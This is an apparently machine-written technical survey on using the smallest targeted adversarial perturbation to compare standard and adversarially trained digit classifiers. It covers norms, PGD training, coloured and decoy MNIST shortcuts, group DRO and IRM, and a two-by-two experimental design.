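# The smallest adversarial perturbation that forces a chosen misclassification, as a measure of robustness in standard and robustly trained digit classifiers

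## Adversarial perturbations, shortcuts and robust training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. One way to compare two classifiers is to measure how far a picture has to change before each of them gives a particular wrong answer. Take an image of a handwritten 3 and choose 8 as the wrong answer; the 3 is then the source digit and 8 the target class. For each classifier, search for the smallest change to the pixels that turns the answer from 3 into 8, and write down its size. That size is the classifier's minimal budget, ε*, for this image and this target. Suppose that a classifier with ordinary training has a minimal budget of 0.05, meaning that no pixel needs to move by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that a classifier with special training against such changes has a minimal budget of 0.32. (Both figures are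 illustrative.)

People usually take the robustly trained model's larger minimum perturbation as evidence that it is harder to fool and depends less on shortcuts. A shortcut is an attribute that goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it, such as ink colour if nearly all the 3s happen to be red. The model is harder to fool almost by definition, provided the search really found the smallest change and the same measure of size is used for both models. The claim about shortcuts needs more support, because the size of a perturbation does not by itself show which features of the image the model uses.

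Adversarial examples have long been linked to shortcut learning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the success of tiny changes to the input as a sign that even very accurate classifiers do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue more cautiously that a successful attack indicates that something like shortcut learning may be happening. Neither claim implies that a classifier is free of shortcuts if it takes a large perturbation to fool it, which is the inference the comparison requires.

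### Images, class scores and adversarial examples

The digits usually come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten numerals long used to train and test classifiers. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A coloured version needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 2,352 in total.

A neural network turns this list into ten class scores, or logits, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The highest logit decides the answer. If an image of a 3 gets a logit of 9 for class 3 and 4 for class 8, with every other class lower still, an attacker who wants an 8 has a gap of 5 to close. A function named softmax usually follows, which converts the logits Z₀ to Z₉ into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can pass for probabilities:

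$$p_j = \frac{e^{Z_j}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes which class wins.

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel of the image x, and the attacker gives the classifier x + δ. Every pixel of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for it to be an image. x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong, although a person would still see the same digit. Formal definitions, such as the one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), replace the human judgment with a limit on the size of δ. This works well only when the limit is small, because a large perturbation may change the digit for people too.

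Producing such an image takes little skill. The University of Toronto course notebook *Adversarial Examples* gives a complete attack on a 5 with 3 as the target class. The attack starts with faint random noise and adjusts it for up to 1,000 rounds to raise the network's probability for 3, with a penalty on large values to keep the noise weak. The final image still looks like a 5 to a person, but the network classifies it as a 3. The perturbation is small, but a smaller one may exist, and ruling that out is the difficulty in finding the minimum.

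### How large is a perturbation?

The rule for measuring the size of a perturbation is a norm, and four are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. (Strictly it is not a norm in the mathematical sense, but everyone uses the name.) The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 there is a common formula, with p = 1 or p = 2:

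$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The norms can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. Compare a few strong specks with a faint haze over the whole image:

| Perturbation of a grey 28 × 28 image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, each changed by 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all 784 pixels, each changed by 0.05 | 784 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The haze is ten times smaller than the specks under ℓ∞ but larger under the other three norms. A minimal budget is therefore meaningful only for a stated norm, and a model can look strong under one norm and weak under another. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they decline to call any norm the best. For colour images, they count a pixel once under ℓ0 even if all three of its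 colour values change.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack must make the classifier choose a particular wrong digit, such as 8 for an image of a 3. An untargeted attack may end at any wrong digit, so the smallest untargeted perturbation of a 3 is the smallest of the nine targeted ones. Changing a 3 to an 8 probably takes a smaller perturbation than changing it to a 4, and an average over targets hides this difference. For each attack, Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

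Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much larger a perturbation must be to force a chosen misclassification rather than any misclassification. They used photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated pictures, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. MNIST digits are smaller than any of these images, so fixing the target may well matter more for them.

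Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why every target class tends to be close. They sampled images that a standard network assigns to a given class with at least 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to a person. In the 3,072-dimensional space of small colour images, these samples spread over about 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class spread over roughly 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies near every point in it, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were also more robust, as the explanation predicts, but this correlation does not show which property causes the other.

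Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and posed the search for the smallest targeted perturbation in almost its present form. They minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, subject to the classifier giving a chosen label and all pixels staying between 0 and 1, but could solve the problem only approximately. Across six models on MNIST, they found average minimal distortions between 0.058 and 0.14 per pixel (a root-mean-square figure; multiplying by 28 gives ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9). In this first comparison, the highest value belonged to a heavily constrained linear classifier that got 20% of the test digits wrong, and the lowest to a small neural network with an error of 1.64%.

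### Standard and adversarial training

Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, θ, to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's answer on image x gets further from the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Standard training minimises the average loss over the n training images as they are:

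$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This formula does not include the points around a training image, so a network can reach a loss near zero on every training image and still classify a nearby point differently.

Adversarial training closes that gap directly. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the loss on each image gives way to the worst loss that any perturbation within a fixed limit can cause:

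$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The experimenter sets the limit ε_train, called the training budget, in advance and uses the same value for all images. The experimenter then measures the minimal budget ε* separately for each image, and it can be larger or smaller than ε_train.

The inner maximum is itself an attack, and no one can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point within the training budget of the original image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Last comes the projection,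 Π: any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value goes back to the nearest permitted one. In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm, step k is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

With a training budget of 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.2 can end anywhere from 0 to 0.5, since it cannot go below 0 (black). A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and the plus sign with a minus sign, so that each step lowers the loss for the target class.

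On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with attacks of 40 steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. After each attack, they updated the parameters on the perturbed images as if these were ordinary training data. Each update needs about forty additional gradient computations. The network also has to be large enough, because very small networks trained this way ended up giving the same class to every image.

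On digits, the standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean test images to 6.4% after a single-step attack of size 0.3. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. Its accuracy fell sharply when perturbations were slightly larger than 0.3. No classifier can stay accurate if an attacker may change each pixel by 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier can give only one answer.

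Adversarial training remains the main form of robust training, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks it as the strongest of the defences judged by experiment rather than by proof. Its gains are smaller on datasets other than MNIST, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Researchers also still compare the perturbation budgets needed to fool standard and robustly trained classifiers. For one of the seed classifiers of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, at the lowest resolution, adversarial training raised the mean squared distortion needed to fool 90% of the images from 1.74 to 4.54 millionths, an increase in ℓ2 length by a factor of about 1.6.

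### Coloured digits and shortcuts

Greyscale digits offer few obvious shortcuts, so experimenters add one. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each digit its own typical colour in the training images and coloured the test images at random. The training set is biased data because an irrelevant attribute, the colour, goes with the label far more often than it will in use. The digit's shape is the core feature, the attribute that determines the label.

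A network can reach a training loss near zero by sorting the training images by either shape or colour, and the loss formula has no term that rewards using shape. Kim and colleagues expect a network to use colour because it is the simpler feature to extract. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives that expectation some theoretical support by proving that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, favours the shortcut in a simplified classification problem.

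Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned only where the objects were. The equivalent check for coloured digits is a test set recoloured so that the colour is random or contradicts the label.

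### Two senses of "robust"

The word "robust" covers both of these concerns, so they are easy to confuse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) distinguishes them. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, and a minimal budget measures it. Distribution robustness is stable accuracy when the data shift, for instance when colour no longer goes with the label, which can be measured by accuracy on a recoloured test set. Anyone who reads a larger budget as a sign of less shortcut use is therefore inferring distribution robustness from a measure of adversarial robustness.

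*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) recommends adversarial robustness as a proxy for robustness to shifts in general, partly because adversarial robustness has a precise formula while general robustness is more abstract. The proxy is sound for some shifts. For example, a larger minimal budget under ℓ2 provably brings more resistance to random noise. But noise consists of small changes to many pixels, which is close to what the budget already measures.

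Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to naturally occurring shifts. On one natural test, which measures errors across neighbouring, nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Even so, the adversarially trained versions of one common network, ResNet-50, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version.

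Adversarial training might help more with a shift in one known attribute, such as the colour of digits, than with the shifts in Taori and colleagues' collection, such as photographs from a new source. Wang and colleagues studied the simpler case using linear classifiers and simulated data with one core feature and one shortcut. Adversarial perturbations during training sometimes raised accuracy after the shift and sometimes lowered it, depending on how closely the shortcut followed the label and how easy each feature was to learn.

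## Preparing the biased digits and the two models

Experimenters plant shortcuts in MNIST mainly by giving each of the ten digits its own colour, colouring two broad classes red and green, or adding a grey patch in a corner. The comparison of minimal perturbation budgets depends on how reliably the shortcut predicts the label in training and how large a pixel change undoes it.

### Ten class colours

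Kim and colleagues drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around the typical colour of its digit. According to the supplement to their paper, Kim (2019), they scaled colour values to lie between 0 and 1, drew the red, green and blue values separately, and redrew any value that fell outside the range. The variance σ² sets the strength of the bias and runs from 0.02 (most biased) to 0.05 (least biased) in steps of 0.005. The randomly coloured test images have the same spread.

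Even a variance of 0.02 is a wide spread, because it means a standard deviation of about 0.14. Class 1 has the mean colour teal, (0, 128, 128) on a scale from 0 to 255, and class 3 has a similar blue, (0, 149, 182). By a rough calculation, a classifier using only colour would distinguish 1s from 3s about 80% of the time at the smallest variance and a little under 70% at the largest. Colour is therefore a weak shortcut for this pair, although the set as a whole is heavily biased.

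Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, followed the same procedure with ten colours chosen to be as far apart as possible. They give the spread as a standard deviation, from 0 to 0.05, whereas Kim and colleagues give a variance. Their largest spread is therefore a variance of 0.0025, an eighth of the smallest that Kim and colleagues used. At a spread of 0, colour and digit match one to one.

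Datasets called "coloured MNIST" also differ in their palettes. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses a different set of ten colours, with a second palette for backgrounds. Reports of minimal budgets on coloured digits should therefore list the colours and the spread.

### Two classes in red and green

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a two-class version. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image by its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colours for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set. In the test set, colour therefore usually indicates the wrong label.

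Because of the label noise, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, compared with 85% for colour, averaged over the two training sets. A network minimising its training error therefore does best to follow colour when the two disagree. Over ten runs, standard training reached a mean accuracy of 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on the training sets, so the networks must also have memorised some of the random labels.

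This version is less suitable than the ten-colour one for measuring minimal budgets. With two classes, each image has only one wrong answer, so a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one, and the experimenter cannot measure how far a 3 is from an 8 in particular. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as correct for the quarter of the images whose labels contradict their shape.

### Patches in the corner

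*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) keeps the digits grey and adds a separate patch as the shortcut. In its Decoy MNIST dataset, each image has a 4 by 4 pixel patch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the patch for digit y has the shade 255 − 25y, so a 0 has a white patch and a 9 has a nearly black one. In the test set, the shade is random. A small network had higher training accuracy on Decoy MNIST than on ordinary MNIST (99.6% compared with 98%), but much lower test accuracy (55% compared with 96%).

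Unlike colour, the patch occupies different pixels from the digit, so a perturbation that alters the shortcut is easy to tell from one that alters the shape. One variant, used in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), puts a patch in all four corners.

### The size of each shortcut in pixels

To colour a digit, one can multiply the grey image g by a colour c, channel by channel, which is how *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the red and green version. Repainting the digit from colour c to colour c′ then takes the perturbation

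$$\delta = g\,(c' - c), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max(g)\,\|c'-c\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \|g\|_2\,\|c'-c\|_2$$

The brightest pixel of a digit is close to 1, so the ℓ∞ size is the largest difference between the two colours in any channel. The ℓ2 size also depends on the amount of ink. A forum post, *MNIST mean and std*, gives 0.1307 as the mean pixel value of the training images and 0.3081 as the standard deviation. The typical ℓ2 length of a digit is therefore the square root of 784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²), or about 9.4. Thin digits such as 1 fall below that. All 16 pixels in a corner patch change by the same amount, so the ℓ2 size is four times the ℓ∞ size.

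The table gives the perturbation that replaces the shortcut of the source digit with that of the target class, calculated from the mean colours or shades:

| Shortcut | Swap | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colours, Kim palette | 3 to 1 (blue to teal) | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Ten colours, Kehrenberg palette | 3 to 4 (green to lime) | 0.50 | 4.7 |
| Ten colours, Kehrenberg palette | 3 to 8 (green to red) | 1.00 | 10.5 |
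| Two colours, 28 × 28 pixels | red to green | 1.00 | 13.3 |
| Two colours, 14 × 14 pixels | red to green | 1.00 | 6.6 |
| One corner patch | 3 to 8 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Four corner patches | 3 to 8 | 0.49 | 3.9 |

According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the network of Arjovsky and colleagues takes 14 × 14 pixel images with two colour channels, so the table includes a row for that size. If the reduction keeps every second row and column, it halves the shortcut's ℓ2 size and leaves its ℓ∞ size unchanged. Colouring the background instead of the digit would nearly triple the ℓ2 figures, because the background covers most of the image.

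If a classifier relied on the colour or the patch alone, completing the swap would make it predict the target class, so its minimal budget for that image and target cannot exceed the size of the swap.

A smaller change is often enough. With two colours, a classifier that picks the nearer one switches at the halfway point, an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, but with ten, another class's colour may lie in between. Halfway from green to red in the Kehrenberg palette, the nearest class colour is maroon, which belongs to 5, so an attacker who wants an 8 has to go at least three quarters of the way. The choice of target matters even more for the patch shades, which lie in a single row in steps of 0.098. Starting from a 3, half a step (0.049) is enough to produce a 2 or a 4, whereas an 8 takes four and a half steps (0.44).

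### Settings for the robust model

Adversarial training should use the same norm in which the experimenter will later measure the smallest perturbation. The usual choice is ℓ∞. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) chose it in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* because PGD training defends relatively well against ℓ∞ attacks, and they considered training against other norms an open question. For grey digits, they kept the training budget of 0.3 and the 40 attack steps used by Mądry and colleagues.

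A training budget of 0.3 is too large for many coloured digits. An attacker needs 0.5 to blank out white ink on black, but a teal digit reaches only 0.5 in its brightest channels, so a budget of just over 0.25 erases it. The same is true of four of the ten colours in the Kehrenberg palette (green, maroon, navy and purple). Training at 0.3 would mean training the network to recognise digits in blank images. A training budget of about 0.1, with the step size reduced in proportion, avoids this for the mean colours, though a wide colour spread will still produce some dimmer images.

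The training budget also determines whether attacks during training can alter the shortcut. At 0.1, they can change the shade of a corner patch to that of a digit one step away, and at 0.3, three steps away. In the Kim palette, 0.1 covers almost half the distance between blue and teal. With pure red and pure green, even 0.3 leaves the original colour clearly dominant. The same adversarial training can therefore disrupt the shortcut in one dataset and leave it nearly intact in another, which is a good reason to report ε_train alongside the size of the shortcut.

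### Methods aimed at the bias itself

Adversarial training uses no information about which attribute is the shortcut. It trains the network against any pixel change within the budget, whether the change affects colour, shape or neither. Two well-known methods target the bias directly, but both require the experimenter to divide up the training data first.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the images by label and shortcut, for example into green 3s, red 3s and so on. It then minimises the average loss of the group with the highest loss, where n_g is the number of images in group g:

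$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Like adversarial training, this minimises a maximum, but the maximum is taken over groups of unmodified images instead of perturbations. A network that classifies by colour does badly on the rare red 3s, and that group then dominates the training. The drawback is that someone must know the shortcut in advance, as Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo point out in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (2025).

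Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built their red and green digits. It needs several training sets, called environments, in which the shortcut differs in strength. To the average loss Rᵉ in each environment e it adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here Φ is the network's output, w is a multiplier that stays at 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the network became slightly more or less confident in all its answers. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A network that relies on colour should therefore be more confident in the second environment, so no single level of confidence is right for both and the penalty stays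 above zero. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both, so a network that relies on shape can reduce the penalty to zero.

IRM raised accuracy on the test set with reversed colours to 66.9%, where a network that ignores colour could reach at most 75%. But IRM is not dependable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports failures on variants of the same task, most clearly when colour is the stable attribute and shape the unstable one.

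Neither method helps if the shortcut has no exceptions. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, give the example of a dataset in which every 2 is red, so that no division into groups can stop a network from associating 2 with red. For ten-colour digits with 20% unbiased training images, they list accuracies of 52.2% for group DRO and 60.2% for IRM on colours that did not occur in training. If a few exceptions exist, a model trained by either method would be worth adding to the comparison, because it should depend less on colour without having been trained against pixel changes.

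### Keeping everything else equal

Small differences in how two experimenters prepare their digits can change a robustness measurement a great deal. Ding and colleagues showed this by making versions of MNIST that a person reads in the same way. One version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. The others blurred the digit by averaging over small squares and then kept, for each pixel, the brighter of the original and the blurred value, which softens the edges of the strokes. For each version they trained one network normally and one adversarially, and tested both on images processed in the same way:

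| Version of MNIST | Clean accuracy, standard training | Accuracy under attack (ℓ∞, 0.3), adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| blurred over 4 × 4 pixels | 99.1% | 90.3% |
| blurred over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 83.1% |

Across all versions, clean accuracy varies by less than one percentage point, while accuracy under attack varies by 15 points. The processing also affects how many test images can be proven safe from attack. A provably robust training method left at most 3% of the rounded digits open to attack, compared with 37.7% of the original ones.

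An example from the same paper shows why this can happen even to a perfect classifier. Suppose the pixels of each image are uniformly random, and the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can fool the perfect classifier on 20% of the images. The images can then be transformed, without losing information, so that the label depends on whether the average of all 784 pixels is above 0.5. The perfect classifier still makes no errors on clean images, but by the paper's formula the same attacker succeeds on at least 96.8% of them, because small changes to every pixel add up.

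Ding and colleagues could not fully explain the effect on real digits. They suspected that rounded images give the attacker less room, since pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, but letting the attack go outside the permitted range did not make it noticeably more successful on most versions. Distances between the classes correlated with robustness but did not fully explain it, since accuracy under attack was 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6% on three versions with equal distances.

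Minimal perturbation budgets are not comparable between digits that were processed differently. Colouring counts as processing, so a budget from grey MNIST cannot serve as the baseline for a model trained on coloured digits. The two models need the same palette, resolution, pixel scaling and smoothing.

The two models also need the same architecture and the same number of training images. When Ding and colleagues cut their network to an eighth of its width, clean accuracy after standard training on the original digits fell only from 99.3% to 98.8%, while accuracy under attack after adversarial training fell from 95.1% to 87.1%. If the standard model were smaller, part of the gap in minimal perturbation size could come from that difference.

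The results also depend on the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training images. Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the accuracy of IRM had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in training and 2.5 on the test set with reversed colours. Networks with similar training accuracy can evidently differ in how much they depend on colour. A single pair of models therefore cannot show whether a difference in budget comes from the training method or the seed, even with more test images. Each kind of model needs several runs, and ten is a reasonable number.

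### A two-by-two design

It is better to train four kinds of model, one for each combination of biased or unbiased data with standard or adversarial training. Comparing a standard model trained on biased digits with a robust model trained on unbiased ones changes both the data and the training method. Training both models on biased digits removes the difference in data, but it doesn't show how much of the larger perturbation budget is related to the shortcut. The unbiased set contains the same digits and colours, but the colours are assigned at random. For Decoy MNIST, the shade of the patch is random. For the red and green digits, each colour has a probability of one half, and the label noise is unchanged.

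| Models compared | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| standard training: biased against unbiased digits | the effect of the shortcut on an ordinary network |
| adversarial training: biased against unbiased digits | the effect of the shortcut on a robustly trained network |
| unbiased digits: standard against adversarial training | the effect of adversarial training when colour is no help |
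| biased digits: standard against adversarial training | the effect of adversarial training when a shortcut is available |

Suppose, for illustration, that adversarial training raises the average minimal budget from 0.05 to 0.32 on biased digits and from 0.07 to 0.33 on unbiased digits. The gains are 0.27 and 0.26. Since the unbiased digits have no colour shortcut to give up, only the 0.01 difference could reflect a change in the use of colour. If the gain on unbiased digits were 0.10 instead, the shortcut would be a much more plausible part of the explanation.

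All four kinds of model must be tested on the same images, in the same colours and with the same target classes. Otherwise the differences in perturbation budget would again mix the effects of training and of the images.

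## Defining the smallest budget for a chosen digit and target

A minimal budget belongs to one model, one image, one target class and one norm. For an image x and a target class t, it is

$$\varepsilon^*_p(x,t) \;=\; \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} Z_t(x+\delta) \ge Z_k(x+\delta) & \text{for every class } k \ne t \\ 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 & \text{for every pixel } i \end{cases}$$

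The condition on the logits Z makes t the model's answer. A tie counts as success. If t had to be strictly ahead, any successful perturbation could be made slightly smaller and still succeed, so no smallest one would exist. In practice, an attack has to go a little past the tie, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02.

The condition on the pixels keeps x + δ a valid image. Stored images allow only 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, but the definition also allows values between them. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem, round the result to the nearest levels and, if rounding makes the attack fail, adjust one pixel at a time. Rounding changes a pixel by at most 0.002, which matters only for very small budgets.

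The budget is zero if the model already assigns x to t. This can easily happen with coloured digits, since a model that relies on colour may classify a 3 as an 8 if the 3 has the usual colour of an 8. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave such images out when they measure targeted attacks. The budget is infinite if the model assigns no image to t.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that more than one perturbation may have the smallest size. Two searches can therefore return different perturbations of that size, so the pixels changed by one search are not necessarily the only vulnerable ones.

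Since the smallest untargeted perturbation is simply the smallest of the nine targeted ones, forcing a target can never take less. With y as the correct class,

$$\varepsilon^*_p(x,\text{any wrong class}) \;=\; \min_{t \ne y}\ \varepsilon^*_p(x,t)$$

Measured values can violate this rule, because an attack finds a perturbation that works, which may not be the smallest. On one MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 size of 1.76 for random targets, while the untargeted DeepFool attack needed 2.11. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a "targeted" run only steers the search towards a class and accepts any misclassification along the way, so its result is not a value of ε*(x, t).

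### The linear case with two classes

The minimum has an exact formula if each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, Z_j(x) = w_j · x + b_j, and only the source class s and the target t exist. Let g be the gap Z_s(x) − Z_t(x), and let v be the weight difference w_t − w_s. A perturbation δ reduces the gap by v · δ, so the attacker needs v · δ ≥ g. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

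$$v \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|v\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Without pixel limits, some perturbation always reaches the bound, which gives

$$\varepsilon^*_p(x,t) \;=\; \frac{g}{\|v\|_q}$$

The best perturbation under ℓ∞ moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight difference. Under ℓ2, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight difference, and under ℓ1, changing only the pixel with the largest weight difference is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the ℓ2 perturbation, whose size is the perpendicular distance from the image to the boundary between the classes, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the best direction for every p ≥ 1.

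Suppose that the gap is 3.0 and that all 784 weight differences have size 0.05. Their ℓ1 norm is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so the ℓ∞ budget is 3.0 / 39.2, or about 0.077. Their ℓ2 norm is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, which gives an ℓ2 budget of about 2.14. A second model with the same gap might use only 49 pixels, each with a weight difference of 0.2:

| Minimal budget, ignoring pixel limits | 784 differences of 0.05 | 49 differences of 0.2 |
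|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.077 | 0.306 |
| ℓ2 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| ℓ1 | 60 | 15 |

The model with 49 pixels is four times as robust under ℓ∞, equally robust under ℓ2 and a quarter as robust under ℓ1. The budgets would be the same whether those 49 pixels lay on the strokes of the digit or in the corners, where a patch serves as the shortcut.

The gap alone does not measure robustness, because doubling every weight and bias doubles both the gap and v but leaves the budget unchanged. Carlini and Wagner saw something similar in a network trained by defensive distillation, a method that inflates the logits. The average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, but the average ℓ2 perturbation for a random target rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

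The formula is a useful guide close to an image, even though real networks are not linear. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The formula can be exact for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that it gives the exact untargeted minimum when the nearest decision boundary is closer to the image than the edge of the linear region containing the image.

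### What the pixel limits change

A black pixel can only get brighter and a white one only darker. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels lie near 0 and 8% near 1, so this limit affects most of a digit image. If a black pixel has a negative weight difference, darkening it would help the attacker, but it can't get any darker.

For a linear model under ℓ∞, the corrected budget is still easy to compute. Let r_i be the distance that pixel i can move in the helpful direction. The budget is the smallest e for which

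$$\sum_i |v_i|\,\min(e,\, r_i) \;\ge\; g$$

In the example with 784 equal differences, suppose half of the pixels have no room to move in the direction that helps the attack. The other 392 must then produce the whole change in the scores, which doubles the ℓ∞ budget to 0.153 and raises the ℓ2 budget by a factor of √2, to 3.03. Leaving out the pixel limits therefore makes a model look easier to fool than it is.

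### Ten classes

With ten classes, t has to beat all nine others and not just the source digit. For linear logits the conditions are

$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; Z_k(x) - Z_t(x) \qquad \text{for every } k \ne t$$

For a targeted attack, the two-class formula gives only a lower bound, because a third class may score higher than both s and t at the point where they tie. This complication doesn't arise for an untargeted attack, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to the boundary between the source class and each rival and take the smallest distance.

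For example, suppose only two mid-grey pixels matter in an image of a 3, and let a and b be the changes to them. The logits are 3 for class 3, 10a for class 8 and 20a − 10b for class 5. According to the two-class formula, an 8 needs a = 0.3 and b = 0. But class 5 then has a logit of 6, so the classifier outputs a 5. The attacker must also raise b to 0.3 to lower the class 5 logit to 3, which increases the ℓ2 size from 0.30 to 0.42. The ℓ∞ size stays at 0.3, because changing a second pixel by the same amount does not increase that norm. An untargeted attack could produce a 5 at an ℓ2 size of only 0.13.

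The same thing happens in neural networks. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that targeted examples are usually farther from the original image than untargeted ones, and illustrates cases where the regions of other classes lie between the source and the target.

A class-specific minimum also appears in work on concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable attributes such as "curved beak" and then compute the class from them. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, scores the vulnerability of such a model towards a target t as one divided by the size of the smallest change that produces t, measured in the 312 attribute values rather than the pixels.

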